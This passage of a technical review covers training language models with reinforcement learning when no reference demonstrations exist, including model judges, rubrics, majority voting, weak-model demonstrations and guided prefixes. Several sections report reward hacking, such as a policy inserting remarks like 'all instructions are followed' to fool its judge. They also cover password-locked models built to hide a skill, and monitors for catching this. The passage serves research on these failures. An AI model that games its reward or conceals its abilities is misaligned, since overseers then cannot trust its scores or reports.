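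A policy can also learn to cause the judge's errors. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a clean checker. The policy did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to a small model's verifier and also found that false positives (wrong acceptances) lowered accuracy more than false negatives (wrong rejections). Average accuracy with GRPO was 48.4% with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Those differences are small, but the model was already solving many of its problems. When a model almost never succeeds, a false negative discards one of its few successes, whereas false positives can outnumber the successes many times over.

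### Rubrics scored by a model

When no verifier exists, a trainer can break quality into a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own checklist, and a model judge scores responses against it. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third earns 0.7. This partial credit can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when none meets every criterion.

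Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such rewards are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses but did not influence training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and measured the weighted share that all three outside judges rejected.

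With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science ones. The training reward kept rising while the outside judges' scores levelled off. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With the strong judge, the share on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%.

Using a better judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. The outside judges compared responses from the untrained model and the model given medical training with the strong judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors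 or unwanted content.

For a task nobody can do, writing the rubric may be harder than applying it. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them. In situation (c), there are no reference answers.

A policy's responses may also include remarks aimed at the judge. Early in the training for *AdvancedIF* (2025), the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. *AdvancedIF* reports that giving the judge extra criteria for detecting such remarks solved the problem in its experiments. This fix works only for tricks that someone has noticed.

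### Judges with critics or debaters

A judge who misses a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. Another model can therefore list possible errors before the judge gives a score. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge rewards the more convincing one. Both methods assume that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. This is plausible when the judge can check each step of an argument, but much less so when the dispute depends on knowledge the judge lacks. A critic rewarded for finding flaws may also learn to invent them.

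A simpler way to help a judge is to let it reason about a response before scoring it. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment that compared such judges with judges that scored immediately. Policies learned to exploit immediate judges of every size. Training against reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. If critics and debaters have the same weaknesses as the judge, adding them could also make responses more persuasive without making them better.

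Results are more encouraging where checking is easier than solving. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the model's judgments became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. A model with prior instruction training improved from about 60% to over 80%. But Countdown solutions can be checked exactly with one line of arithmetic, so this result provides little evidence about situation (c).

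### Agreement among the model's own answers

Another substitute rewards a rollout when its final answer matches the most common answer in its group. The trainer needs no answer key, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same. The assumption is that correct attempts are more likely than incorrect ones to reach the same answer.

He et al. show mathematically why rewarding the majority answer mainly strengthens what the model already prefers. Suppose the trainer holds the majority answer fixed, rewards the model for giving it, and penalises drift from the current policy with strength β. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, repeated updates eventually give it all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

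In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the agreement reward worked about as well as true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on 128 or fewer problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. They think that small sets lead the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour much.

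Agreement is least reliable on the hardest problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty, and Gupta and Joshi give its figures as about 26% on MATH-500 and 73% on the 2024 AIME. When the model never gets a problem right, the majority answer is always wrong. Suppose all 16 rollouts fail and the most common answer appears three times. Those three rollouts get a reward of 1, and the other 13 correctly get 0. About 81% of the rewards are right, but the only answer rewarded is wrong. STONE, described in a later section, uses agreement on easier problems instead.

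Wrong majorities do less damage than this suggests if the batch also contains problems that the model can solve. Wilson and colleagues found that the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested. Mistakes on different problems pushed the parameters in different directions and largely cancelled out. Training with true answers still worked better. After 20 steps of it, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.2% after majority-vote training and 74.7% before training.

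A small amount of outside checking can help a great deal. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the trainers rewarded the majority answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true answers.

### Labels chosen for mutual consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across a whole set of examples instead of within one problem. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels statements such as "this solution is correct" as true or false. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels to raise the score

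U = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − I

The first term is high when the model can predict each label y_i from the other labelled examples, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The second term, I, counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same question correct. α sets the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the method can give every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

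Fine-tuning on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy at recognising correct solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for true labels. Wen and colleagues also tried a task that models do better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their method reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, while human annotators reached 60%. This is the best evidence here that a model can supply a better training signal than people.

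They then used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the comparison also depends on how reliable its scores are.

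The method can find only concepts that the model already uses readily. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to guess this preference, and the method did no better than chance. This kind of failure may not be visible in the labels, because labels for ordinary poetic quality could be just as consistent. Wen and colleagues therefore want people to check whether the model has understood a concept as intended. The method could provide a judge for a task beyond human ability, but the policy would still have to produce something worth rewarding.

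### When reward rises and accuracy does not

All these substitutes can fail without any drop in the training reward. In one majority-vote run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes when this happens. Let A be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the true success rate is A(1 − h). Suppose training raises A from 40% to 60% but also raises h from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by half, but the success rate falls from 36% to 30%. In the paper's continuous-time model, the success rate falls whenever A·dh/dt > (1 − h)·dA/dt.

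They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Two worlds can have the same verifier and policy, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same responses, rewards and updates in both, so a monitor with access only to these can't distinguish them. More logging doesn't help, because the trainer needs outside information about which accepted responses are correct.

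A second judge can provide some of it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same separate set of tasks every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores was a sign of reward hacking. This catches errors only where the judges differ, so it may miss a policy that has learned to get high scores from judges in general. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They measured how likely the policy was, without the rubric, to produce the responses it gave with the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, while the training reward gave no useful sign of when to stop.

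Checking accepted attempts directly is better still, and a small sample can be enough. With the faulty judge above, the reward starts at about 5% when true success is 0.1%, and could rise to 100% with almost no change in true success. Checking 20 accepted attempts would nearly always reveal that most were wrong. In situation (c), nobody can check attempts at the task itself. The trainer can mix in similar problems with known answers, but this shows only whether the judge works on those problems, not whether it works on the harder ones.

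### Whether the filter sets the ceiling

These failures seem to support harsimony's claim in *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022) that the quality of the filter limits what a model can learn from its own output. A model that writes short stories and trains on the ones that pass a filter should improve only until the filter can no longer tell its good stories from its very good ones. The writer gwern replied that this view was too narrow and proposed asking where new information comes from.

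AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from a simulator of the game, which contains everything needed to work out strong play. More computing can therefore keep producing better moves to learn from, with no expert to grade them. By contrast, repeatedly training a model on its own majority answers adds no outside information. It can make the model give its best answer more consistently, but gwern expected this to work essentially once, and later results from He and colleagues fit that prediction well.

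An inaccurate checker can sometimes help because it adds information that the model's own answers lack. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a tool's verdicts had a precision of only 25% to 39%, yet using them to weight the votes gave better results than plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verdicts as a strict filter made results worse. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain, since a much more accurate answer checker improved one trained policy by only 0.8 points.

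But filter quality still matters a great deal when a judge is the only source of information. In another of the survey's comparisons, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A fixed judge in situation (c) can teach a policy to satisfy that judge, and any answer it can't distinguish from a good one earns the same reward. harsimony's claim fits this case much better than situation (b), because a proof checker there needs no knowledge of how to find a proof, and each valid proof the model finds is new information. The checker stops being informative only when the model proves every theorem it is given, and harder theorems can then make it useful again if the model proves at least a few of them.

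## Demonstrations from weaker models

Even a poor demonstration can seed reinforcement learning if imitating it makes some of the policy's attempts succeed. Suppose a large general model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a small specialised model solves it once in 50. If imitating the small model raises the large one's success rate to 1%, the share of 32-rollout groups with at least one success rises from 0.3% to 27.5%. Reinforcement learning can then make the policy better than its demonstrator, because each rollout's advantage depends only on how it compares with the policy's other rollouts in the group.

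A weaker model can help even when no person can do the task. It may be weaker overall but better at that one task, for instance because it needs so little compute that it can be trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Even a partial demonstration can be enough if the stronger model can continue from where it ends.

### The procedure

The trainer first chooses a weaker model, preferably one that writes out its reasoning. This model attempts each training problem, often several times, and the trainer keeps the attempts that pass the verifier. At a success rate of 2%, collecting 500 good examples takes about 25,000 attempts, which is practical with a small model. If nothing passes, the trainer can use attempts that received partial credit, or unfiltered ones, at a greater risk of teaching mistakes. Filtering for correctness will not remove unrelated traits that the weaker model's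 outputs may carry, which a later section covers.

The stronger model then gets a short round of SFT on these examples. The trainer regularly samples it on separate problems and switches to reinforcement learning once a useful share of groups contains a success. Longer SFT also pulls the stronger model towards the weaker model's mistakes. One sign of this is that the stronger model increasingly gives the same wrong answers as the weaker one.

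### Guide policies in robotics

Robotics researchers used weak demonstrators in this way before language-model developers did. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses two policies. A fixed guide policy controls the robot for the first h steps of an attempt, and the learner controls the rest. At first h is nearly the whole attempt, so the learner only has to discover the last few moves. Each time the pair's performance reaches a set threshold, the trainer lowers h, until the learner acts alone.

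*Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) gives the example of a guide policy that can move a robot arm to a block but can't pick the block up. The learner figures out how to grip the block and gradually takes over moving the arm to it as well. The method requires only that the guide do better than random exploration.

In one experiment, a simulated arm earned a reward only for lifting any object. A policy that imitated 20 successful demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time. An established reinforcement learning method with the same 20 demonstrations in its data ended at 0%, but reached 91% with the imitating policy as a guide. When the arm had to lift one particular object, imitation succeeded 5% of the time, reinforcement learning without the guide 29%, and reinforcement learning with the guide 54%. With 20,000 demonstrations, imitation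 alone reached 92% on the easier task, and the guide added little.

A guide can also be too weak. In the largest simulated mazes, the learner scored zero with a guide trained on 1,000 recorded steps and about 35 out of 100 with one trained on 100,000. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that the learner can inherit the guide's biases, and that a guide trained to stand still would make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

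Their theory shows what a guide has to provide. On a task built like a combination lock, simple random exploration takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a guide, the growth is only polynomial, provided that at every step h

d*_h(s) / d^g_h(s) ≤ C

where d*_h(s) is how often the best policy is in situation s at that step, and d^g_h(s) is how often the guide is. The guide has to reach the right situations reasonably often, but it may choose the wrong action in every one of them. This is a much weaker requirement than coverage of complete answers.

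Copying the guide into the learner worked badly for many of these robot controllers. Their training relies on a second network, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and an untrained critic soon ruined the copied policy. GRPO has no critic, so a language model can go straight from imitation to reinforcement learning.

### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known experiment of this kind in language models is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by GPT-2, a far weaker model, and GPT-4 then outperformed GPT-2 across a range of language tasks, as Awano and Suzuki (2026) recount in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The experiment was meant to model people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues found that they had to stop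 training early, before the strong model learned to reproduce the weak model's errors.

The strong model surpassed its teacher by imitating it, with no reward for correct answers. A likely reason is that the weak model's mistakes are harder to imitate than its correct judgments, because the mistakes follow no rule that the strong model already knows. With enough training, the strong model can learn the mistakes too.

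### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid a skill and then tried to recover it. They fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, such as the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

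A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Weaker demonstrations, from Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own accuracy but often left them far below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples.

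Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewards without any demonstrations. In one method, they sampled 640 solutions per round, fine-tuned the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never reached a right answer. Models locked to produce random tokens gave no correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward.

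In the next experiment, the model imitated a few solutions from a mediocre demonstrator before reinforcement learning began. The demonstrator, Pythia-7B, was better than Pythia-1B but well below the hidden skill. Starting with imitation often led to high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The combination worked best when imitation ended earlier than accuracy on separate problems suggested.

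This result is encouraging for the procedure, but these models were built to have the skill. The training that hid it also taught them to show it on cue, so a little more training could bring it back. Greenblatt and colleagues had also first trained the weak models on good solutions, which made occasional successes more likely. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

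The results also support the earlier point that training overcomes deliberate underperformance more reliably on tasks people can demonstrate than on tasks they can only check.

### Reasoning traces from smaller models

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested weak demonstrators on models with no lock. The students were three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The teachers were smaller Qwen2.5 models already trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. Each teacher wrote one solution per training problem, and the student learned to imitate these solutions through SFT.

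Yuan and colleagues compared training on all the solutions, on only those with correct final answers, and on only those with wrong final answers. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

| Student and teacher | Before | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B taught by 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B taught by 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
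| 32B taught by 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

On MATH-500, the 1.5B teacher scored 59.0% and the 7B student 60.2%. After imitating the teacher's correct solutions, the student scored 79.0%, close to the 80.2% that it reached with GRPO. Yuan and colleagues express this as the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the GRPO-trained student that imitation closes:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 94%

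Training by imitation took about 1/25 as long as training with GRPO. On another test, the student scored 62.5% and its GRPO-trained counterpart scored 57.5%, but that test has only 40 questions, so the difference is two answers.

The teacher's habit of reasoning at length mattered more than its accuracy. On the 40-question test, a 32B model without the GRPO training scored 42.5%, and the 1.5B reasoning model scored 27.5%. Yet the 7B student scored 52.5% after imitating the 1.5B model and only 40.0%, no better than before, after imitating the 32B model. On MATH-500, it scored 71.2% after imitating the smaller teacher and 67.2% after imitating the larger one.

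One of their examples shows how a wrong solution can help. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of one to ten subsets of {1, …, 10}, each contained in the next. The teacher found the right formula, 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10, but got the wrong answer because it took the last digit of 5^10 to be 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student used a wrong formula and skipped most of the reasoning. After training on the teacher's solutions, it set the problem out as the teacher had and got the arithmetic right. A student can evidently learn a teacher's approach without copying its mistakes, at least when the student is better at arithmetic.

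Imitating a very weak teacher can make the student worse. The smallest teacher, with half a billion parameters, scored 32.2% on MATH-500, and imitating all its solutions lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Imitating only the correct solutions raised it to 69.2%. Filtering therefore matters most when the teacher is very weak, although it also leaves the fewest examples in that case.

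Part of the improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer at all. The 7B student started at 14.1% on GPQA, below the score of about 25% expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. The experiment ended after imitation, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would have improved the students further. The method also doesn't avoid the problem of first successes, since the teachers learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems they could sometimes solve.

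### Wrong drafts from other problems

If solutions with wrong answers can help, how much does the content of a demonstration matter? *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) tests this in an extreme case. It used reinforcement learning to train Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on prompts that each contained a problem, a draft from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a warning that the draft might contain errors. Mathstral-7B never trained to reproduce the drafts, and it took the tests without them.

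Deng varied whether the draft was correct and whether it was written for the problem in the prompt or a different one. Before training, the learner scored 54.2% on MATH-500.

| Draft in the training prompt | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% |
| Correct, for the same problem | 57.2% at best, then about 36% |
| Correct, for another problem | 69.0% |
| Wrong, for the same problem | 70.4% |
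| Wrong, for another problem | 72.0% |

The drafts that looked most helpful did the most harm, because the model learned to copy the answer from the prompt instead of reasoning. Deng suggests that a wrong draft for the same problem leads the model to make small repairs, and that a correct draft for another problem can mislead it by analogy. A wrong draft for another problem offers no shortcut, so the model has to solve the problem itself. The model trained with these drafts also gave the longest and most varied responses of the five versions during training.

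The method gained only 1.2 percentage points over plain reinforcement learning, but it led at all five late checkpoints that Deng tested. Deng also reports that the method let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the 2025 and 2026 AIME, pass@1024 was about 72% in both years, compared with 58% and 63% for the untrained model. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On the 2024 AIME, plain reinforcement learning did better.

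Deng's own checks weaken the claim further. Two language models, with some manual review, checked 239 solutions with correct final answers to problems that some models had solved and others hadn't. They found that 96.7% of the solutions depended on faulty reasoning. The clearest success was on a 2026 problem that the untrained model failed in all 4,096 attempts. The model trained with mismatched drafts answered it correctly 74 times, five of them with a sound derivation. But the model trained without drafts answered it correctly 157 times, so the drafts were not responsible for the success.

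Still, the small gain on MATH-500 can't have come from the drafts' solutions, which had nothing to do with the problems. The drafts may have changed how the model searched, or added variety to the prompts. None of the five versions used unrelated, non-mathematical text, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Greenblatt and colleagues had seen something similar. Fine-tuning a locked model on a few more samples of the weak behaviour slightly raised its accuracy on two of four tasks, although those samples contained nothing of the hidden skill. An improvement after training on weak demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a method from them. A trainer can test for this by repeating the run with demonstrations from the wrong problems. If most of the gain remains, most of it did not depend on the demonstrations' content. Such gains are probably limited mainly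 to skills that a model already has, because a model that has never found a necessary step can hardly learn it from a demonstration that doesn't contain it.

### Failed attempts and shared reasoning

Failed attempts can also be informative when compared with better ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a weak agent, based on Llama-2-7B, repeatedly attempt tasks such as simulated science experiments. They merged attempts with the same opening actions into a tree. Each fork shows which next action led to better results, which helps locate the decision that caused a failure.

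The stronger model, Llama-2-13B, learned either to prefer the better branch at each fork or to imitate the best path found by searching the tree. On the science tasks, the weak agent's average reward was 41.2, and Llama-2-13B trained on expert demonstrations reached 53.6. It reached 55.4 by learning from the forks and 58.2 by imitating the best paths. In a test with another model on household tasks, pairs taken from forks raised the average reward by 2.2 points, compared with 0.7 for random pairs of better and worse attempts.

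The weak agent had first trained on expert demonstrations, so this isn't an example of starting without them. The tree also depends on differences in reward between attempts, so it can't help when every attempt scores zero.

In Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Allspark* (2026), a weak model contributes reasoning while a strong model works on a problem. During training, two copies of a small model take turns extending the same chain of reasoning. One copy stays fixed and gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the other, the teacher, to write passages that help the fixed copy answer correctly. A stronger model then replaces the fixed copy, and neither it nor the teacher is trained further.

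Liang and colleagues tested this on 96 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A 276-billion-parameter teacher raised the accuracy of a 975-billion-parameter model from 78.1% to 81.6%. It also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, by 11.5 percentage points. Part of Kimi's gain may come from the test procedure, which prompted for a final answer when Kimi worked with the teacher but not when it worked alone.

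In a smaller experiment, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 96.9% on mathematics problems without a teacher, 96.1% with an Allspark teacher, and 89.8% with a teacher trained only to solve problems itself. Helping another model solve problems evidently takes a different skill from solving them.

Allspark never changes the strong model's weights, so by itself it doesn't give reinforcement learning a starting point. A trainer could collect the joint solutions and use them as demonstrations, but Liang and colleagues did not test this. In the smaller experiment, they also trained the teacher only on problems that the small model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. This excludes the problems it never solved, which are the ones where demonstrations would be needed.

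### Whether the skill was already there

Most of this evidence is open to the objection that the weak model may only have drawn out a skill the strong model already had from its earlier training. If so, we can learn little from the results about tasks that neither model can do.

Awano and Suzuki give this reading a mathematical form. They represent each prompt and response as a vector x with d dimensions, and the true reward as a sum of parts, one for each task:

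r*(x) = Σ r_k(θ_k · x)

To learn task k, a model must find the direction θ_k. The theory assumes that earlier training has already narrowed the strong model's search to a subspace whose dimension s is much smaller than the full dimension d. Learning from the weak model's scores then takes on the order of s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of d. The weak model's own training still depends on d. In this theory, the strong model needs few steps because it has already done most of the learning. The weak model's errors partly limit the accuracy that can be guaranteed for the strong model, whereas a reward from a reliable verifier imposes no such limit.

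The best reply is that a seed only needs to draw out a skill. Raising a success rate from one in a million to 1% makes training possible, wherever the ability came from. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the reinforcement learning that follows adds skills or sharpens old ones.

The robot experiments give stronger evidence than this reply requires. Imitating 20 demonstrations produced a guide with a grasping rate of 19%, and reinforcement learning with that guide reached 91%, so most of the final performance came from reinforcement learning. However, people could supply those demonstrations, and failed attempts do little harm in a simulator.

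The language-model experiments have not yet shown the same result on a task that neither model can solve. Before any help from a weaker model, Yuan and colleagues' 7B student already solved 60% of MATH-500, and Mathstral-7B solved 54%. A direct test would use a task with a reliable verifier on which the stronger model fails several thousand attempts in a row. It would compare traces from a weaker model with the same number of traces from unrelated problems.

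## Examples written by AI systems that have extra help

A weaker model can supply demonstrations only if it sometimes succeeds at the task. When no available model succeeds in an ordinary attempt, an AI system may still succeed with help that the policy won't have in normal use. Its successful attempts can then serve as the demonstrations that reinforcement learning starts from.

### How an AI system can write an example that no person can

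The help may be more computation, which lets a system make thousands of attempts at one problem, search through many plans, or retry after reading a report of what went wrong. It may also be more information. In a simulator, for example, the system can read the exact position of every object, while the policy being trained gets only camera images. The system may also be given the answer and have to write only the reasoning that leads to it. A verifier discards the failures, so even an unreliable system can produce good examples.

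If the policy solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.4% chance of containing a success, so the policy would almost never learn from this problem in ordinary training. Sampling until one attempt succeeds takes 2,000 attempts on average, but the trainer has to do it only once and can reuse the example at every later step.

An AI system that is given the answer can write an example more easily, but the example's reasoning is harder to check. If the answer is 117, the system can end any chain of reasoning with 117, and a verifier that compares final answers will accept it. The trainer needs a different check, such as a proof checker or a test of whether the policy does better when the prompt includes part of the reasoning without the answer.

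### Training target or guidance

A trainer can use a verified example as a target, by having the policy imitate it or by adding it to a group as an extra rollout. The trainer can instead use the example as guidance, by putting some or all of it in the prompt, letting the policy write the rest, and rewarding only what the policy wrote. The update leaves out the guidance, so the policy doesn't learn to reproduce it.

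Imitation trains the policy on the real prompt, but it can replace the policy's own way of reasoning with an unfamiliar one. If there are few examples, the policy may also memorise them, which makes its rollouts too similar for reinforcement learning to find anything better among them. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, saw this after fine-tuning a model on one correct solution per problem. Its single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Guidance avoids this problem, but the policy practises on a prompt that it will never see in use, so the method works only if the skill carries over to the original prompt.

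### POPE

Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), a method from 2026, uses the opening of a known solution as guidance. For each hard problem, the trainer cuts the solution at evenly spaced points and has the untrained model continue from each cut. The guidance is the shortest opening, or *prefix*, from which the model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, the trainer uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The trainer instructs the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Training then uses equal numbers of guided and unguided copies of the problems.

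The POPE experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives success rates on those hard problems and on the 2025 HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
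| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with guided copies (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Imitating a prefix and the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

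POPE raised pass@16 by almost ten percentage points over ordinary training on the same problems, which suggests that it made more of them solvable. The gain in pass@1 was only two points. Ordinary training did surprisingly well because the untrained model could occasionally solve the problems. Its average success rate was 0.6%, and a model can easily fail 128 times in a row at that rate. Up to about 11 of 256 groups of eight rollouts would still contain a success, which was evidently enough to get training started. The experiment is therefore good evidence about very hard problems but weak evidence about problems with a success rate of zero.

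Imitation did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even when the model imitated a prefix followed by its own successful ending, its outputs became less varied, and later reinforcement learning solved practically no more hard problems than it did without the imitation. The robot experiments described below had the opposite result, so the case against imitation is limited to models that already reason well in their own style and have only a few hundred examples to imitate.

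### Changes to the objective that did not help

The POPE paper also tested ways to increase exploration in ordinary training. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, often made training unstable without making more problems solvable.

They then loosened the clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. This should let a rare success have a larger effect, but the policy's choices became more and more random. According to the developers, a few updates can't make a whole unlikely solution probable, and instead mostly raise the probability of scattered tokens in it, such as "Wait", while lowering the model's confidence elsewhere.

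Training directly for pass@k did worse as k increased. In the version they tested, a correct rollout in a group of n gets a weight of k/n, and an incorrect one gets

(k/n) · ρ

where ρ is the chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts, chosen at random, include a correct one. If the whole group fails, ρ is 0 and there is still no update. If one rollout in eight succeeds and k is 4, ρ is 3/7, so each failure gets 43% as much credit as the success. The objective gives this credit to encourage variety, but on a hard problem it weakens the one useful signal in the group.

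### Easy problems that slow down hard ones

Mixing in easy problems during training, so that the policy always has something to learn from, can make the policy much worse at hard ones. In the table, adding 256 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 cut it to 2.2%.

The developers attribute this to *ray interference*, an effect known from earlier reinforcement learning research, in which progress on tasks that already earn reward holds back progress on the rest. The update formula may explain why. On average, a problem contributes p · g_s to the policy update, where p is the success rate and g_s is the direction that makes successes more likely. If g_s is about the same size for two problems, one with a 25% success rate contributes 250 times as much as one with a 0.1% success rate, so the update favors the easier problem where the two directions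 conflict.

The developers isolated the effect by training the model on one hard problem together with one easy problem. A related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one. An unrelated problem with a similar starting success rate made learning slower than training on the hard problem alone. Adding a guided copy of the hard problem, also matched for starting success rate, worked best. The guided copy gives the policy frequent rewards, as an easy problem does, but for steps that the hard problem needs.

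When the training data included guided copies, adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the hard ones only from 15.5% to 14.0%. This may be POPE's most useful result, since developers usually train on mixtures of easy and hard problems. A curriculum of easier problems can still work, as a later section describes, but those problems have to use the same skills as the hard ones.

### How the skill reaches the unguided problem

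The policy never learns to write the prefix, so it isn't obvious why training from the prefix should help when the prefix is absent. POPE proposes that guided training teaches the policy to finish from promising points, so on the original problem it only has to reach one of them. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so during guided training the policy may restate or rework the prefix, which would give it practice at getting from the problem to a promising point.

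They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the guidance. Success on guided problems went up, but pass@32 on the unguided ones went down. In one example, the model trained with the normal instruction used several ideas from the guidance when it later worked alone, while the other model took a different approach. This fits the explanation well, but the solutions were compared on only that problem.

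Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) object in *Off-Context GRPO* that such training improves success on the guided prompt, when the goal is success on the original one. In their experiments, the skill carried over to the original prompt less well in smaller models. With models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, guided training ended up performing worse than plain GRPO.

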